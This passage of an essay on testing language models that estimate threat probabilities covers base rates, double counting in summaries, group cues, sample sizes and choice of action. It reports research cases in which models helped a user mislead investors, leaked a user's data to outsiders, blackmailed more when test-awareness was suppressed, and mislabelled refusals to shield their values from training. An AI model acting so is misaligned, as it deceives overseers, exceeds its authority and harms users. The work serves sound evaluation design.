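Lowering the base rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 divides the starting odds by 101, from 1:99 to 1:9,999. The log-odds should therefore fall by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 101, whatever the signals are. For example, if the signals have a combined likelihood ratio of 99, the probability should drop from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The size of the fall shows how much of the information a model used. If its answer goes from 90 to 85 per cent, its log-odds have fallen by about 0.46, a tenth of the correct amount. Testers who looked only at the direction of the change would miss that the fall was too small. The test is fair only if testers keep the likelihood ratios the same and state in the prompt that only the base rate has changed.

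When a test repeats a fact across several records, the prompt has to include how each record was produced. Exact copies of one record should add nothing, but three officers who each interview the same informant may each learn something slightly different.

A test that repeats a fact in exact copies is probably easy, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions. It also reports that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even if nothing confirms that the source is genuine. A harder test would reword the fact three times and put the versions under three official-looking headings, while keeping all three traceable to one record.

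This test also needs a control, because a model could pass by ignoring everything after the first report. In the control, the third report comes from someone who observed the fact separately, so suspicion should rise.

### Innocent explanations and group cues

In the migrant example, adding the sentence "He arrived in the country three months ago" should reduce the chance of a threat from 1 in 67 to 1 in 1,300, a fall of about 3.0 in log-odds. Adding an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as that he is left-handed, should not change the chance.

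A model might pass because it has learned to lower its suspicion whenever a file mentions migration. To catch this, testers can add the same sentence to the file of a man with none of the five signals. His chance of being a threat should then rise from 1 in 722,000 to 1 in 76,000, because the absence of the signals is weaker evidence of innocence for a migrant.

Explanations that users give for their own behaviour need separate test cases. Suppose 80 per cent of innocent users with a certain set of signals would say that they are writing a novel, and 40 per cent of attackers with the same signals would say so too. The claim should then halve the odds of a threat. A model would fail the test if it cleared everyone who mentioned a novel, or if it gave the claim no weight.

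A separate test changes a person's group and checks whether the score responds correctly. Testers should use it mainly in ambiguous cases, where the dispatch audit found larger shifts. The score should change by the calculated amount if the group explains the signals, and stay the same otherwise, so testers have to decide which kind of case they are writing before they run it. They should report both the average shift and the average size of the shifts regardless of direction, because a model that is too harsh on a group in half the cases and too lenient by the same amount in the other half would have an average shift of zero.

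The BBQ bias benchmark is a useful precedent, but a model can answer "unknown" to every ambiguous question and still give two people different threat scores. On questions with a clear answer, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one, which is a small sign of overcorrection. In threat assessment, similar overcorrection could lead a model to overlook good evidence against a member of a stereotyped group.

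### Signals spread over several conversations

A chatbot may learn the five signals in five conversations held weeks apart, keeping only a short summary of each. Its final probability should be the same as if it had read everything in one file, regardless of the order of the conversations.

Summaries can easily cause double counting. Suppose five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, arrive one per conversation. Their combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, so with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the correct probability is 2.4 per cent. If the system writes a summary after each conversation, repeats all the earlier signals in it, and treats every summary as new evidence, the first signal counts five times, the second four times, and so on, for a total of 15. The ratio becomes 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, and the probability rises to 99.9 per cent.

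Testers could check whether summaries lose an innocent explanation by having the user mention a novel in the first conversation and ask the suspicious questions in later ones, then reversing the order. If the score changes, they can read the summaries to see whether the explanation is missing or the model didn't use it.

Current audits are weakest in roughly this area. Anthropic lists limited coverage of very long interactions, in which software condenses earlier text to save space, as a blind spot of its audit. That work concerns how models behave over time and does not specifically address whether they double count signals from a summary.

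### Real threats and the choice of action

A system that never flags anyone produces no false alarms, so the test has to include threats. Some should be obvious, such as a user who names a victim, a method and a date. Others should be detectable only from weak signals that really are independent. The non-migrant with all five signals is a good example, because his file can match an innocent migrant's except for one line. If a model clears both men, its threshold for flagging people is probably too high. If it flags both, it isn't accounting for how migration explains the innocent man's signals.

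Testers should report the share of threats missed alongside the false-positive rate. The test set can contain far fewer threats than innocent people and still give a useful estimate of this share. If a system misses 20 of 200 threats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 7 to 15 per cent.

A verdict also has to lead to a sensible action. The options might be to answer the user, ask a question, refuse, pass the case to a human reviewer, or report it outside the company. The correct choice depends on costs, which the prompt can state. If p is the probability of a threat, acting is worthwhile when

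p / (1 − p) > harm of acting against an innocent person / harm prevented by acting against a real threat

Suppose missing a threat is 100 times as bad as needlessly referring an innocent person to a reviewer. The model should then refer anyone whose odds of being a threat are better than 1 to 100. In the migrant example, it should refer the man with five signals if his group is unknown (odds of 1 to 66), but not if he is known to be a migrant (odds of about 1 to 1,300).

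A test that asks the model only for a probability would miss large differences in its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 access to the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs the model helped him mislead investors. In another it refused to send the misleading notice, and in a third it passed information from his laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors. Although the founder was guilty in this scenario, Lynch and colleagues argue that refusing further help is safer than leaking, because the model may be wrong about a user's guilt and can't undo a disclosure.

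This is a good reason to score refusing and reporting separately. The test could also use Petri's harmless scenarios, varying the number and strength of the signals while keeping the conduct harmless. Reporting clean water to the authorities would be wrong at any probability.

### How many innocent cases are enough

If a system's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate after a test with no false alarms, which is roughly 3/n. The table shows this limit for tests of various sizes, assuming that every case is innocent and the system flags none of them.

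| Innocent cases, none flagged | Highest rate not ruled out | Published test of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Each model's runs in one scenario by Lynch and colleagues |
| 250 | 1.2% | XSTest |
| 4,100 | 1 in 1,400 | Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | – |

Lynch and colleagues say their 20 runs are enough to establish that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models. Showing that a behaviour is rare takes far more cases than showing that it happens. A single false alarm during testing raises the number of cases needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the false alarm rate to about 47,000.

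The 30,000 cases have to be different from one another. Suppose testers write 1,000 cases and run each 30 times, and the results of any two runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated signals, these 30,000 runs are worth about 1,900 independent ones, which is enough to support a false alarm rate of 1 in 650 but no lower. Asking one language model to write all 30,000 files could cause a similar problem, because the files might all leave out the same kind of innocent person.

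As with calibration, a random sample would contain too few innocent people with suspicious combinations of signals. In the migrant example, only about 15 of 30,000 innocent people would have all five signals. Even if the system flagged none of those 15, it could still be flagging up to 18 per cent of such people. Testers should therefore sample innocent people with suspicious combinations separately and report their false-positive rate on its own.

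Short written cases cost little to run. Shao and colleagues collected about 47,600 answers from four commercial models for $99.45. Tests in which a model works through files and uses tools would cost much more per case, so a company might run those on a few hundred cases and use short prompts for the rest.

Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough, because it would produce 50,000 false alarms among 500 million users. Supporting a claim that the rate is as low as 1 in 5 million would take 15 million innocent test cases without a false alarm. For rates that low, a company would learn more by following up a sample of the flags its system raises in actual use.

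### How far invented cases can be trusted

Anyone writing a test case decides how the signals overlap, but a real file doesn't record the overlap and is usually longer and messier. A good result on invented cases therefore doesn't show that a system is safe to use on real people. A bad result is more informative, because a model that double counts related signals when the prompt states the correlation is unlikely to do better when the prompt leaves it out. Agencies could make the tests more realistic by adding old cases whose outcomes they know from random checks. They would need to remove names and other identifying details without removing the innocent explanation.

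Models may also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. To make this less likely, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios for Petri 2.0 and added a classifier that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' explicit remarks about being tested by a median of 47 per cent, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its rate of blackmail in an older scenario from 0 to about 7 per cent.

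Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters a great deal when the test measures how it acts, but little when the case states the probabilities and the test only checks whether the model can do the calculation. A model that detects signs of a test might become more cautious about reporting people or quicker to flag the danger, and nobody has measured which is more common with weak signals. The best available setting for tests of action seems to be Dish, an add-on to Petri that Anthropic describes as running a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use.

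When Anthropic made its scenario more realistic, it moved the opportunities for bad behaviour later and surrounded them with ordinary material, and some models then missed them. A low false-alarm rate in a realistic test could likewise mean that the model never noticed the signals. Placing signals of real threats in the same positions would reveal this, because the model would miss those too.

Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. They told the models that a label of "non-compliant" would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 per cent of its answers, and in some of them it acknowledged the refusal in its reasoning. When the researchers reversed the stated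 consequence, the share of wrong labels fell to 17 per cent. Most models from other companies made far fewer such errors, though the transcripts involved values that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend.

A model could similarly work out that a man is almost certainly innocent and report him anyway because it thinks a report can do no harm. Comparing the model's stated probability with its action would reveal this. The model might also understate the probability that he is guilty to protect him from the police, which would show up when testers compare its stated probability with the exact answer. The experiment also shows the risk of relying on a language model to grade the results. A simple program can check a probability or record whether the model sent a report, so testers need a judge model only for actions that are hard to classify.

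Some people would rather accept many false alarms than miss a mass killing. If a threat could kill hundreds of people, a quiet check on someone with a 1 in 1,300 chance of being dangerous may well be worthwhile. The severity of the harm should lower the threshold for acting, but it doesn't make the person more likely to be a threat. Testers can check whether a model separates severity from probability by changing only the number of possible victims in a case. The stated probability should stay the same, even if the model's action changes. If the model raises its estimate because the potential harm is greater, it will mislead whoever reads the score next, and that person may then account for severity a second time.
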